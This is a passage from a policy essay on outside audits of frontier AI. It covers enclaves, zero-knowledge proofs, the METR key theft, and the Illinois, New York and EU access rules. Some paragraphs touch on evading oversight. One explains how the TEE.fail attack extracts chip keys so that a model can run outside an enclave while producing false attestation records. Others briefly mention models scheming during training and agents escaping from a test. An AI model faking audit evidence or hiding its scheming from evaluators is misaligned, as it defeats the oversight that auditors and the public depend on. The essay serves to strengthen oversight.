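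The main expense was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, not computing. Both should take less time if developers and auditors reuse standard contracts and software. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

### Attacks on the hardware

An enclave's guarantees depend on the chip's cryptographic keys staying secret. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech broke enclaves made by Intel and AMD with an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between the processor and its memory, watched the traffic and worked out the keys. They could also obtain keys that undermine Nvidia's secure mode. An attacker with those keys could run a model outside the enclave while producing false records that it ran inside.

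The attack requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most hackers but not the company that owns the data centre. The Gemini trial used Intel and Nvidia technology in Google's cloud. Nothing suggests that Google tampered with it, but an auditor who does not trust a developer should not rely on an enclave in the developer's own building. A neutral data centre with guards and tamper-evident seals would be safer, though someone would have to inspect it in person.

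Auditors could also repeat the test on enclaves from different manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues observe that this makes a false result less likely, because a cheat would have to break every type of chip, but makes a leak more likely, because one broken chip is enough to expose the weights and the questions. Repeating the test therefore makes sense only when a dishonest score is a greater worry than theft.

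### Proving a score without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it or requiring anyone to trust a chip or a host. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then runs the test and produces a proof that the committed weights get a particular score on particular questions. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the model's design, the questions and the score are public, while the weights and activations stay secret. Checking the proof takes far less computing power than producing it.

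The proof protects only the developer's secrets, because the questions are public. An auditor could partly solve this problem by revealing the questions after the developer has published its commitment, when it is too late to retrain the model on them, but each set of questions would then work only once. The proof also doesn't show that the questions measure anything important or that customers get the committed model. Showing that customers get the committed model would require a proof with every answer the developer sold.

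Proving time is the greatest obstacle. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured how long it takes to prove a single run of three versions of GPT-2 on a text of 16 word fragments. It took 104 seconds for the smallest version, with about 124 million weights, 222 seconds for the middle one, with 355 million, and 526 seconds for the largest, with 774 million. The time grew nearly in proportion to the size of the model, but more slowly with the length of the text. Going from 4 fragments to 32 multiplied it by about 1.8.

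Specialised systems are faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, one such system, took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama 2 with seven billion weights and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. At that speed, proving a 500-question test would take 54 hours on one machine, and proving three million requests would take 37 years. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a single run of a model with a trillion weights would take about 15 hours to prove.

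The same paper presents a much faster method that takes only milliseconds to commit to a run and produce a proof. Its security depends on an assumption about how models behave instead of on standard cryptography, and each proof reveals some of the weights. A developer of a closed model could hardly accept such disclosure over thousands of questions. For now, zero-knowledge proofs are practical for small models, such as a filter or a program that ranks job applicants, and for short tests of medium-sized ones. Enclaves are more realistic for the strongest models.

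### The theft at METR

Developers also worry that an auditor with honest staff might have poor security. METR (2026) disclosed in August that a thief had stolen one of its API keys in March and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free.

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, through an app written largely by AI. A bug silently disabled the app's login page, leaving the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, asked an agent for its API key and got it. METR's own tests regularly produced heavy usage and strange error messages, so nobody noticed the extra traffic. METR also had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

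The key worked only on models that were already public. The researcher had no access to unreleased models, versions without safeguards, hidden reasoning or companies' confidential information, which METR keeps behind separate barriers. METR's investigation, which an outside security firm checked, found that the attacker took only the key.

A second incident, in May, harmed METR much less but is stronger evidence for the developers' objection, because METR's own mistake had left sensitive material outside the protections that held in March. Someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers scanned its systems, tried stolen passwords and sent its staff deceptive messages. At about the same time, a bug in METR's public website made it possible to read unpublished test results, and the database behind the site contained some outputs from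 sensitive models that should not have been there. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes that the hackers, who had briefly probed the same part of the site, never discovered how to exploit the bug.

Evaluators are likely to remain targets. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how, in October, an intruder used an inactive account to take 29 keys from Comet, which makes software for testing AI.

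A stolen key lets a thief use a model, but not copy its weights. The danger is modest with a public model but serious with a version that will help with any cyberattack. Three weeks of unnoticed access to such a version could do far more harm than the loss of $600,000 in credits. Auditors therefore need keys that expire quickly, work for only one project and have spending limits. The developer should also watch for unusual use, which it can detect from traffic volumes without reading the questions. METR has since shortened the life of its credentials, added spending alerts, separated its public website from its internal systems and hired a head of security. A small auditor may struggle to pay for these measures, so the price of an audit should cover them.

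The theft is a good reason not to give auditors long-lasting remote access to the most dangerous versions, but a weak argument against audits in general. With an enclave, the auditor never receives the weights or open-ended access to the model, and a thief who stole the auditor's login would still need the developer's approval to run a new program. Auditors who work on site don't need remote credentials. Developers are vulnerable to theft even without auditors, so an audit should be judged by how much risk it adds.

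### What still needs people on site

Auditors can already use enclaves to check how a model scores on a fixed set of secret questions. They can test many claims about refusals, bias and factual knowledge this way, as long as they trust the host or can inspect it. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to be especially useful for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies, where the questions are particularly sensitive. The GLM-5.1 trial suggests that auditors could also examine the internal states of a large model, though no developer has yet allowed this with a large closed model.

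Testing safeguards against determined attackers is harder, because skilled testers change their approach after every answer. If both sides had to approve each attempt, the test would take too long. They could instead approve a chat program once and let the auditor type anything into it inside the enclave. Testing a claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill would also require fine-tuning the model, which none of these trials included. The hardware can do this, since Khan and colleagues measured training as well as ordinary use in the secure mode. But the two sides would need to agree on what happens to the altered model afterwards. The obvious solution would be to delete it with everything else in the enclave.

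Enclaves could also help auditors check claims about the answers ordinary customers get. To test the claim that a model gives fewer than one dangerous answer per million requests, the developer could load its usage logs into an enclave, where the auditor's grading program would count the dangerous answers. The auditor would learn the total without reading anyone's conversations, and the developer would not learn how the grader worked. But the program can only count answers in the logs the developer loads, so someone would have to visit the company to check that the logs were complete, for example by tracing a random sample of known requests through its systems.

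Claims about a company's conduct depend even more on visits. Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess training runs as well as finished models, because signs that a model is scheming may appear during training and then disappear from view. MINT Research describes three levels of access in its proposal. At the first, evaluators test unfinished versions of the model, which they could do on machines the developer controls, with limits on how much data leaves. At the second, they examine the training data and the model's behaviour during training, some of which could be done in an enclave. At the third, they review how the developer responded to each warning sign, including changes it made partway through training. They would have to read internal records and question the people who made the decisions, and would learn secrets that no enclave could keep from them.

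## What a legal duty of access has to specify

A developer and an auditor who trust each other can settle most of these arrangements by contract. A developer forced by law to give access may provide only what the wording clearly requires, so a single vague word can determine what the auditor gets to see.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. The House had passed it 110 to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no House amendment, so the final audit terms are those the Senate passed.

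Much of the Act, including the size thresholds, follows California's SB 53, but the audit requirement is new. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with Section 10. That section covers the safety framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of risks from internal use and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

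Under the Act's text, the audit does not cover all the Act's obligations, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says it does. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15, which the audit does not cover, so the auditor need not check whether the developer reported incidents on time.

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. How much is necessary depends partly on the framework, which the developer writes, so a developer can narrow the audit by committing to less. If the framework commits the developer to testing every model for hacking skills before its staff use it widely, the auditor needs the test records and usage logs, but a memo may be enough if the developer commits only to considering appropriate tests.

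The Act does not define "materials", and it is unclear whether the word covers running tests on the model. Courts often interpret a general word in light of the words around it, and here most of those words suggest documents. The Act mentions taking notes, copying and "on-premise review", and the auditor's report has to describe the information reviewed. EU legislators, by contrast, gave the Commission separate powers to request documents and to request access to a model.

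An auditor who wants to run tests also has good arguments. The Act's list of materials is expressly open-ended. The Act also requires the auditor to have experience of working with experts in the safety of frontier models, which would be odd if the audit only involved comparing dates. And the auditor has to check whether the developer has complied with the ban on false statements. If a developer states that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the developer's own test report shows whether it had grounds for the statement, but an auditor may have to test the model to learn whether the statement is true. Letting an outsider use a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment under the Act, so an audit would not oblige the developer to publish a release report.

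The narrower reading still fits the wording better, and a developer that refused to let the auditor run tests would have a reasonable defence. Legislators could have settled this by adding a few words about testing.

The developer may also impose security protocols, such as confidentiality, review on its own premises, and limits on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials. Review on the premises is a sensible precaution after the theft at METR. Limits on notes are more troubling, because an auditor without notes could compare a release date with the date on a test log, but could not analyse thousands of agent transcripts or keep the record that another auditor would need to repeat a test. The Act does not require the protocols to be reasonable, and it names nobody to hear an auditor's complaint that they are unreasonable.

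Finally, the auditor has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting. Frontier AI has no such standards yet. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". The first auditors will largely have to invent the standards, with some influence from the developers that hire them.

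### New York's bill

New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a verification bill, S10373, in May 2026, and an identical Assembly bill, A11636, followed on July 29. Both bills would amend the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026; New York State Assembly, 2026). They went to committee, and neither has become law. The legislature's two-year term ends with 2026, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January.

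Under the bill, a large developer would hire a "third party verifier" every year to determine whether it had followed its safety framework and whether its redactions were lawful. The verifier would also check whether the developer's statements about catastrophic risk conflicted with the findings, and identify where the framework was too unclear to judge compliance. Such a review might have exposed the ambiguity in OpenAI's framework before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

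The verifier would start with nearly the same right of access as the auditor in Illinois, including to "any other materials reasonably necessary" for the assessment. But by July 1, 2028, a state office would have to issue regulations setting the level of access that makes "a meaningful assessment of compliance" possible. It would review them every year. The RAISE Act creates this office and funds it with fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

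Leaving the details to regulations would let the office specify fine-tuning for claims about dangerous skills and documents for claims about governance, and change the list as methods improve. But the office could also set the level of access too low, because companies pressured it or because it lacked expertise. And if the bill passed early in 2027 with its dates unchanged, verifiers would work for more than a year under the undefined phrase.

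### Who can start an audit, and of which models

Under both state texts, an audit begins when the developer hires an auditor, and neither lets an official order an extra one. If a developer's AI agents escaped from a test a week after its yearly audit, Illinois might wait almost a year for an auditor to investigate. A law therefore needs to list the events that trigger a right of access, such as a major new model, a serious incident or a reasoned suspicion, and let someone other than the developer invoke that right. It should also limit developers' ability to dismiss an auditor partway through, because a company that disliked the early findings could otherwise switch to a more lenient one.

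The law must also cover models that nobody outside the company can use, since developers test and use their most capable models internally before selling them. Illinois law does this fairly well, because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it and requires the framework to address internal use.

Some models could still fall outside the duty. A small model trained on a larger one's answers might fall below the computing threshold despite having some of the same dangerous skills. A developer might withdraw a model after an incident and argue that nothing remains to audit, so the duty should continue for several years after withdrawal. A revenue threshold also misses a company that spends heavily but sells little. A broader October proposal from Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright addresses that gap by covering developers that have spent more than $1 billion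 on frontier models over three years. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the proposal would also make these companies submit to state-licensed examiners.

### Depth, speed and preserved evidence

If the law does not specify how deep access must go, a developer can offer the auditor the same chat product that any customer gets. Different claims require different levels of access, so the law could give the auditor whatever access is needed to check each claim, and a regulator could keep an up-to-date list of the access that common claims require.

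A right to send requests is of little use if the developer accepts too few a day. The three million requests needed to check a failure rate of one in a million would take more than eight years at 1,000 a day. To finish in 20 days, the auditor would have to send 150,000 a day, or about 1.7 a second around the clock. Legislators can entitle the auditor to the speed and volume that the test requires, but they should not write figures like these into a statute. The European Commission can set minimum speeds in each decision.

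Deadlines prevent a developer from delaying until the audit's findings no longer matter. Illinois gives the developer 30 days to publish the audit report after receiving it, but sets no deadline for giving the auditor access to files or for finishing the audit. A company could hire its first auditor in December 2028, take four months to produce the records and publish nothing until well into 2029. By then it might have replaced every model the auditor examined. A law could allow, say, 10 working days for documents and 20 for access to a model, with less time after a serious incident.

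The law also has to make developers keep the evidence until the audit. Illinois requires developers to keep unredacted documents for five years, and each audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years. Neither state text requires them to keep the models or the logs of what the models did. A developer could therefore lawfully delete a troublesome model before the yearly audit, leaving only its own account of how the model behaved. A duty to preserve models should begin when the company first uses them, before anyone asks for access. Preserving logs raises privacy concerns because they contain private conversations. The law could require developers to keep a protected sample until the next audit is complete, and to stop deleting anything relevant once an incident is discovered.

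### Security conditions and staff interviews

A developer that sets its own security conditions may not distinguish those that protect the weights from those that mainly protect the company from embarrassment. Requiring auditors to work on a company laptop is easy to justify, but forbidding them to write down test scores is much harder to justify because it prevents them from supporting their conclusions.

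A neutral technical referee could settle disputes over the conditions a developer places on access. The developer would have to explain which danger a condition addresses, and the auditor would explain what the condition would keep them from doing. If the condition prevented the auditor from answering the audit's question, the developer would have to propose another secure method that allowed an answer. Without a referee, the auditor must accept the developer's terms, resign, or report that the work was incomplete.

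A duty to provide "materials" does not obviously cover interviews. The Illinois auditor has to assess whether the company has given senior staff the power to implement its controls. An organisation chart cannot show whether a safety manager who objected to a release would be listened to, so the auditor would have to ask the manager. A law should let the auditor choose whom to interview and speak to them without their bosses present.

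Employees also need protection when they answer. Section 20 of the Illinois Act, like SB 53, protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to officials or to certain colleagues, but it does not mention the auditor. But the Illinois General Assembly amended the state's general Whistleblower Act, which now forbids retaliation against an employee for disclosing "any violation" of the AI law in good faith. The amendment does not limit who may receive the disclosure, so it probably protects an employee who tells an auditor about a violation.

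Protections that cover only reports of a violation or a substantial danger leave out ordinary answers to auditors. An engineer might tell an auditor that a biology test was poorly designed, which could be very useful but need not involve either. After the dismissals at OpenAI, a simple rule protecting any truthful answer to an auditor's question would be especially valuable.

### Reports, costs and protection for auditors

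Whoever redacts the report can hide its most important finding. In Illinois, the developer publishes a summary and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". It has to describe and justify the redactions, but the copy it sends to the state is redacted too. The Act exempts any unredacted reports the state holds from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. But it gives officials no right to demand one. The next year's auditor can see the unredacted version and might object to an improper redaction, but not until a year later.

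New York's bill handles this better. The verifier would write and publish the summary, and the developer would only have to link to it, so the developer could not rewrite an unwelcome conclusion. State officials could inspect the full report, but the state would still need the technical expertise to understand it and the will to act on it.

Both state texts leave the developer to pay the auditor, but neither specifies who pays for computing time or for the developer's engineers. An auditor that had to pay these costs from a fixed fee might choose a cheap test over a good one. The law should require the developer to provide the computing time and forbid it from setting a spending limit that prevents a necessary test.

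Auditors also need legal protection. A safe harbour would cover good-faith testing, but an auditor who published a harsh conclusion might still be sued for breaching confidentiality or damaging the company's reputation, so an audit law should also protect honest findings. Illinois lets the developer impose confidentiality on the auditor, with no exception for an auditor who discovers an imminent danger. The Whistleblower Act protects employees and may not cover outside auditors. A law should let the auditor alert the state directly, without waiting for the yearly report.

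### What happens if the developer refuses

Illinois penalises developers for failing to have an independent audit, but not specifically for denying the auditor access. The attorney general could plausibly argue that an audit done without the necessary materials is not the audit the Act requires, but a developer that had hired a qualified firm and received a signed report would contest this. The auditor could not go to court, because only the attorney general may enforce the Act. New York's bill avoids this problem by penalising any breach of its verification section, which includes the duty to give access.

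Even if courts accepted the argument, Illinois could collect at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If each year's refusal counted as one violation, a developer could refuse for five years and owe no more than $13 million. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, that would be about 0.03% of its five-year total.

A law could add two remedies that do not depend on the size of a fine. It could allow a court to order access. It could also require the auditor to list every claim it was unable to check, and bar the developer from making those claims in public until someone had checked them. The second remedy would give a company that wanted to advertise its model as safe a reason to grant access, even if the court case took a long time. It would do little against a company that made no claims about the model.

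| Term | Illinois Act | New York bill | EU evaluation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from January 2028 | Sent to committee, not passed | In force since August 2026 |
| Who starts the process | The developer, once a year | The developer, once a year; only accredited verifiers from 2029 | The Commission |
| Internal models | Covered if training passed the threshold | Covered if the RAISE Act applies to them | Disputed |
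| Depth of access | "All materials reasonably necessary" | A similar phrase, with the level set by regulations | Whatever suits the evaluation, including the weights |
| Speed and volume | Not specified | Not specified; regulations could cover it | The Commission may set minimums |
| Deadline for giving access | None | None | Set in each decision |
| Duty to preserve models | None | None | None in the access rules |
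| Who sets security conditions | The developer | Regulations must protect secrets | The Commission sets the conditions of access |
| Staff interviews | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the access rules |
| What officials see | A redacted report | The full report on request | The evaluation itself |
| Maximum penalty for refusing access | None specific to access; $1 million, then $3 million, if the refusal means there was no proper audit | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

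### A request to test an internal model

Suppose that in 2029 a California developer has an internal model that is better at breaking into computers than any model it sells. Hundreds of the developer's research agents run on this model. The developer's framework commits it to preventing such a model from acting without human approval, and it has stated publicly that its safeguards work. An auditor asks for two weeks to attack the safeguards on the developer's machines. The developer replies that the model is too sensitive to show to anyone outside the company.

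In Illinois, the auditor can argue that the test is reasonably necessary because Section 10 covers both the framework and the public statement. The developer instead offers to show its own test reports in a locked room where nobody may take notes. It argues that "materials" means documents and that its security protocols are lawful.

The auditor can't compel access, but because Section 10 includes the duty to give it, the auditor can list the refusal as a deviation from that section and state that nobody outside the company has checked the safeguards. If the developer then redacts this passage on security grounds, it has to describe the redaction, but the passage will also be missing from the state's copy. If the attorney general sues anyway, the company may have replaced the model long before a court decides what "materials" means.

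In New York, assuming the RAISE Act had become law unchanged, the verifier would first have to show that it applies to the model. Pozza, Scott and White's article describes the Act as covering frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. A model that runs only in other states, for staff there, might fall outside the Act. The verifier has a much better case if the company's New York researchers use the model.

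The verifier would then check the regulations. If they allow tests of internal models on the developer's machines, the refusal is a clear breach, and the attorney general would not have to argue about whether a proper audit took place. If they mention only documents, the verifier is in a worse position than the auditor in Illinois, because the developer could point out that the state had considered the question and chosen less access.

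A private auditor could not make the request under the EU's evaluation power. It would have to persuade the Commission to act, and the Commission would have to establish that the AI Act applies to a model the developer has never sold. If the company used the model only for research in California, the request might well fail for that reason. If the Act did apply, the Commission could order the developer to provide access by a fixed date. The developer could argue that the request went further than the evaluation required, or challenge it in court. A general objection that the model was too sensitive would probably fail, because the access rules already let the Commission ask for the weights and bind its experts to confidentiality.

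The developer may be right that the model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but supervised tests on the developer's own machines would remove much of that danger. A law could let the developer choose any secure arrangement that would let the auditor answer its question. If the two disagreed, a referee would have ten days to decide. Classified information would need separate treatment because a state cannot authorise an auditor to see federal secrets, so a federal body would have to run the test.

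### Trade secrets and candid records

Developers can object that forced access puts their most valuable property at risk. US courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned a pesticide company's research data, the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep secret. The Court rejected the claim for data the company had submitted when the law made no such promise.

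The decision is a stronger argument against publishing secrets than against showing them to an auditor who must keep them confidential. It also suggests that legislators should set the terms of access in advance, so that companies know them when they hand anything over. Confidentiality protects secrets only partly, because auditors remember what they learn and might later work for a competitor. New York's bill would let the state forbid a verifier's staff from joining a developer for some time after leaving the verifier. The Illinois Act has no such rule, although a developer could try to put one in its contract.

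The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. Audits exist largely to help regulators find violations, so this is a weak reason to do without them. But a company that feared lawsuits might write less down or send its safety discussions through lawyers, leaving the auditor with less to read. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep dated records of tests and release decisions, and by stating that the auditor may see those records even if a lawyer was copied in.

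### Searches and compelled speech

The US Constitution also limits how officials can inspect a business. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest records to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. Officials have more freedom in a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and selling firearms, but it is not clear that courts would treat frontier AI as one of them.

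This objection is weak against the Illinois audit, because a private firm examines the records and officials receive only a redacted report. A developer might reply that a state cannot avoid the Constitution by making companies hire their own inspectors. An American law with the EU's powers would be more vulnerable to the objection. Legislators could largely meet it by giving the developer a few days to contest each demand before a judge or independent hearing officer. The developer would have to preserve all the evidence in the meantime, because the delay would otherwise give it time to delete some.

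The First Amendment restricts laws that force people or companies to speak. Courts have usually let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court decided that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Those reports would have revealed the companies' opinions on controversial subjects.

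A developer could argue that its views on catastrophic risk are opinions of the same kind. This argument might threaten the duty to publish a framework, but it is weak against a duty of access, since showing an auditor a log does not require the company to express a view. Publishing the audit is somewhere in between, because an audit can contain both facts, such as the date of a test, and judgements, such as a statement that the safeguards are inadequate. New York's bill is safer on this point than the Illinois Act, because the verifier would publish its own judgement and the developer would only link to it. Both texts also provide that if a court strikes down one provision, the rest survive.

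### Federal law and duplicate audits

Congress could override all these state laws. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but a presidential warning does not cancel state laws, and six months later *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Illinois and other states were increasingly regulating it. In July 2026, several members of Congress proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules, including independent audits, and aims to avoid a patchwork of state regulations (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A revised version from Representative Lori Trahan would not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026).

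Frontier models are used nationwide, so there is a good case for a single federal audit. But if Congress replaced the state audits with only a duty to publish, the public would lose the outside check. Illinois has prepared for this possibility by letting a developer follow a federal regime instead of the state's only if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that California and New York have similar provisions but, unlike Illinois, do not require the federal regime to include independent audits. The White House accord would probably not qualify, because it creates no requirements.

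A developer that chose a federal regime and then failed to meet its standards would violate the Illinois Act. Illinois could therefore penalise the breach even if the federal government did not.

Duplicate audits are a more practical concern. One company could face audits in Illinois and New York, an auditor under the White House accord and external evaluators under the EU code. Cooley notes that the EU's Digital Services Act also requires independent audits of very large platforms and search engines, which now include ChatGPT's search function. The cost would be manageable. Three audits at $1 million each would take 0.6% of the yearly revenue of a company that only just met the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The greater waste would be of people's time, since specialists are scarce and the company's safety staff would have to answer the same questions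 several times.

The three states' laws overlap enough that an auditor could run one set of tests and write a separate report for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a national standard in practice. States could also share the reports they receive. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for confidential safety reports.

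Illinois currently accepts only federal rules in place of its own, so a New York verification would not satisfy the Illinois Act. Illinois legislators could change this by recognising another state's audit, provided that the auditor had at least as much access and Illinois officials could read the full report.
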